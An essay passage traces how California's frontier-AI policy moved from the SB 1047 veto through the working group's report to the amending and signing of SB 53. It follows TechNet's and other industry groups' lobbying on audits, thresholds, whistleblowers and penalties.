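When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to report on how California should govern the most advanced AI models. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener later told a committee that the group included "one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047", whom he did not name.

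The working group posted a draft on March 18, 2025, the day after Boykin started at TechNet, and took comments through an online form until April 8. The final version of June 17, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them.

Some commenters objected that AI companies had been more open about risk than the tobacco and oil companies the draft used as warnings. The final report still uses both cases, but says that AI companies do not necessarily share those industries' motives. The working group also added newer evidence of risk and sharpened its criticism of rules that depend only on computing power.

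### What part TechNet had

There is no record of TechNet helping to write or review the report. All 23 credited contributors came from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment. Of the 24 outside reviewers of the draft, 22 listed a university or research institute as their affiliation and two listed none.

TechNet may still have sent a comment. The group promised not to publish responses or attribute them to anyone, and its form required only an email address, so a comment from TechNet would be public only if TechNet had released it.

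Several organizations did publish their comments on the draft report, including ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology firms, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and the Greenlining Institute (2025), which works on behalf of communities of color. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI also published theirs, some of them on liability and insurance, in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*. The AI Alliance, in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, asked the working group to explain why California needed new AI rules when existing laws could often suffice.

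No comment from TechNet has turned up. TechNet may have sent one privately or left commenting to its allies. Boykin had been in his job for only three weeks when the comment period closed.

### The recommendations beside the 2024 objections

The working group did not endorse or oppose any bill. It called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish more information about their models and outsiders should be able to check it.

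The group disagreed with the coalition's claim that the threats did not appear imminent. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence for some of these threats had grown since the veto, and even since their own March draft. They cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. They also argued that a government can act on sound predictions before any harm occurs, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

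The two sides came closest on thresholds, the tests that decide which developers a law covers. Like the coalition, the working group thought training computation was a poor measure of risk on its own, and suggested using it at most as a first filter. It saw more promise in testing what a model can do or measuring its effects once people use it, though it admitted that both are hard to do reliably. But the working group still considered thresholds necessary and was discussing which model developers should have duties, while the coalition wanted the state to leave development alone.

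The group recommended that developers disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, test models before release and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It preferred that developers publish this information rather than report it privately, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. The group accepted part of the coalition's concern about company secrets. It wanted specific vulnerabilities reported first to the people who could fix them, and thought developers could share sensitive commercial information with the government if the government kept it secure.

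The working group also made third-party assessment a central recommendation. Many companies' terms of service discourage outside safety research, so the group proposed legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. It also favored requiring developers to report incidents after a model's release, which it called "adverse events", and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a narrow list of harms, because some reporting systems in other fields had collected too many trivial reports.

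The group also suggested using existing regulators where possible, which fit the coalition's dislike of a new one. The group wanted states to align their rules without waiting for Congress. It said little about fine-tuned models, the subject of the coalition's most detailed complaint. It suggested in a footnote that lawmakers might give original developers and later modifiers different duties, but it did not settle who should be liable for harm.

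### SB 53 and the July hearing

For most of the first half of 2025, Wiener's SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. After the working group's final report, he amended it to require developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. He told the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on July 16 that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". Unlike SB 1047, it did not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut a model down.

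The committee's staff wanted the bill to go further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. One required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. Staff compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams.

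Staff drew their case for audits largely from the working group, which had argued that independent checks might have led to earlier action on climate change. But the committee designed the yearly audit itself. The group's most concrete proposals for outside assessment were to protect researchers and create better channels for reporting flaws. Some of the group's commenters had warned that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified evaluators, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030.

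Daylami, speaking for CalChamber, said it was "heavily concerned" about the audits. She argued that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. The working group had concluded the opposite, writing that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". Daylami had a stronger argument about New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Staff had cited it as a precedent for audits, but she pointed out that the version New York's legislature passed did not require them. When staff compared the two bills in September, they no longer claimed that RAISE required audits.

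Boykin spoke next, for TechNet alone. He said TechNet was "respectfully opposed to SB 53 unless it is amended" and supported the bill's goals of transparency and safety. This was a softer position than Hoffman had taken on SB 1047, and CalChamber had made the same change.

Boykin did not mention audits or the working group. His first objection was that once a company passed the computation threshold, the bill applied to all its models, including small ones that posed little risk. This was partly right. Under the bill, a developer's safety protocol could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but the developer had to explain how it chose them. He also worried that detailed disclosures about cybersecurity and testing would expose trade secrets or help attackers, and he thought incident reporting might work better at the national level.

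The chair noted that the line of opponents was shorter than it had been for SB 1047. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for that bill, said she would support this one but urged Wiener to spend the next two months working out his differences with the opposition.

### What changed by September

Wiener's amendments of September 5 gave industry much of what it had asked for. The table compares those amendments with the July requests, most of which come from a coalition letter that the committee reprinted. The committee named only CalChamber as the letter's author, but TechNet almost certainly signed it too, because in September TechNet and two other groups referred to "our July 12th letter" and repeated one of its points.

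| Industry request in July | The bill after September 5 |
|---|---|
| No mandatory audits (Daylami's testimony) | No audit requirement |
| Leave out low-risk models from large companies (Boykin's testimony) | Covers only models above the computation threshold |
| Base the bill on a model's risk, not its developer's size | Strictest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million |
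| No power for the Attorney General to redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology advises the legislature instead |
| Fewer overlapping definitions of risk | "Dangerous capabilities" folded into "catastrophic risk" |
| Let developers use their existing model cards as transparency reports | Allowed |
| Do not define contractors as employees | No whistleblower protection for contractors |
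| 60 days to correct a violation | No such period |

In its July letter, the coalition had suggested protecting contractors under a different label, "covered person". The amendments to the bill went further and removed contractors' protection altogether. Staff noted that outside testers and auditors lost protection as a result.

The September text also lowered the maximum penalty for the most serious violations and raised it for minor ones. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a maximum of $10,000, and a developer had 30 days to correct its first one. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with penalties set according to severity.

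Staff wrote in September that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". That is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the record of the SB 1047 veto, but it does not show how much of the influence was TechNet's, because CalChamber and others had made many of the same requests. Wiener was also consulting Newsom's administration and had said in July that he needed its agreement.

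### TechNet's September letter

TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it again. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, quotes at length from a joint letter by CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but this letter discussed the September 5 text. The three groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and then used the working group's report to argue for further changes.

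The signatories began with developer size. SB 53 now imposed its strictest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and they quoted the working group's warning against "generic developer-level thresholds". The quotation was accurate and relevant, as the group had pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. But the signatories left out the group's statement that a revenue exemption may be appropriate if lawmakers want to protect startups, which was one of Wiener's stated aims.

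The bill required any developer above the computation threshold, whatever its size, to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. The signatories also wrote as if it ignored smaller companies, but they had a point about enforcement, because the civil penalties that staff described applied only to the large companies.

The signatories were less convincing when they cited the report on the subject of disclosure. SB 53 required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The signatories said the working group "warns against this level of disclosure" and quoted its advice to handle specific vulnerabilities carefully. That advice concerned wider disclosure, while these summaries would be confidential. They also complained that a report every three months was unnecessary,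 but did not mention that a developer could propose another reasonable schedule.

Contrary to the report, TechNet and its allies argued that whistleblower protections should cover only reports of illegal conduct, so that the scope would be clear to everyone. The working group had identified that restriction as a gap in existing law, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports.

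The dispute over fine-tuning also returned when the signatories asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The question mattered less than in 2024 because SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by a model. But the July letter had raised the practical problem that a developer might have to report an incident involving a system it did not control.

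Finally, the letter called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive. The new maximum allowed such a fine, but the requirement to consider severity made it unlikely.

Anthropic, which would have to comply with the bill, supported it. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reprinted, the company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other leading developers already followed, and would keep competition from pushing them to cut back on those practices. In 2024 the coalition had offered to support a later California bill. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047 and drew heavily on the report Newsom had commissioned, yet TechNet was still asking for changes in September 2025.

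### The signing

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office said the law would install "commonsense guardrails" while encouraging innovation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

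Some of TechNet's allies had opposed the bill more firmly. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom for a veto and SIIA issued a statement against the bill. The summary lists TechNet among the groups that wrote to Wiener asking for amendments. No reaction to the signing from TechNet or Boykin has turned up, but either may have commented.
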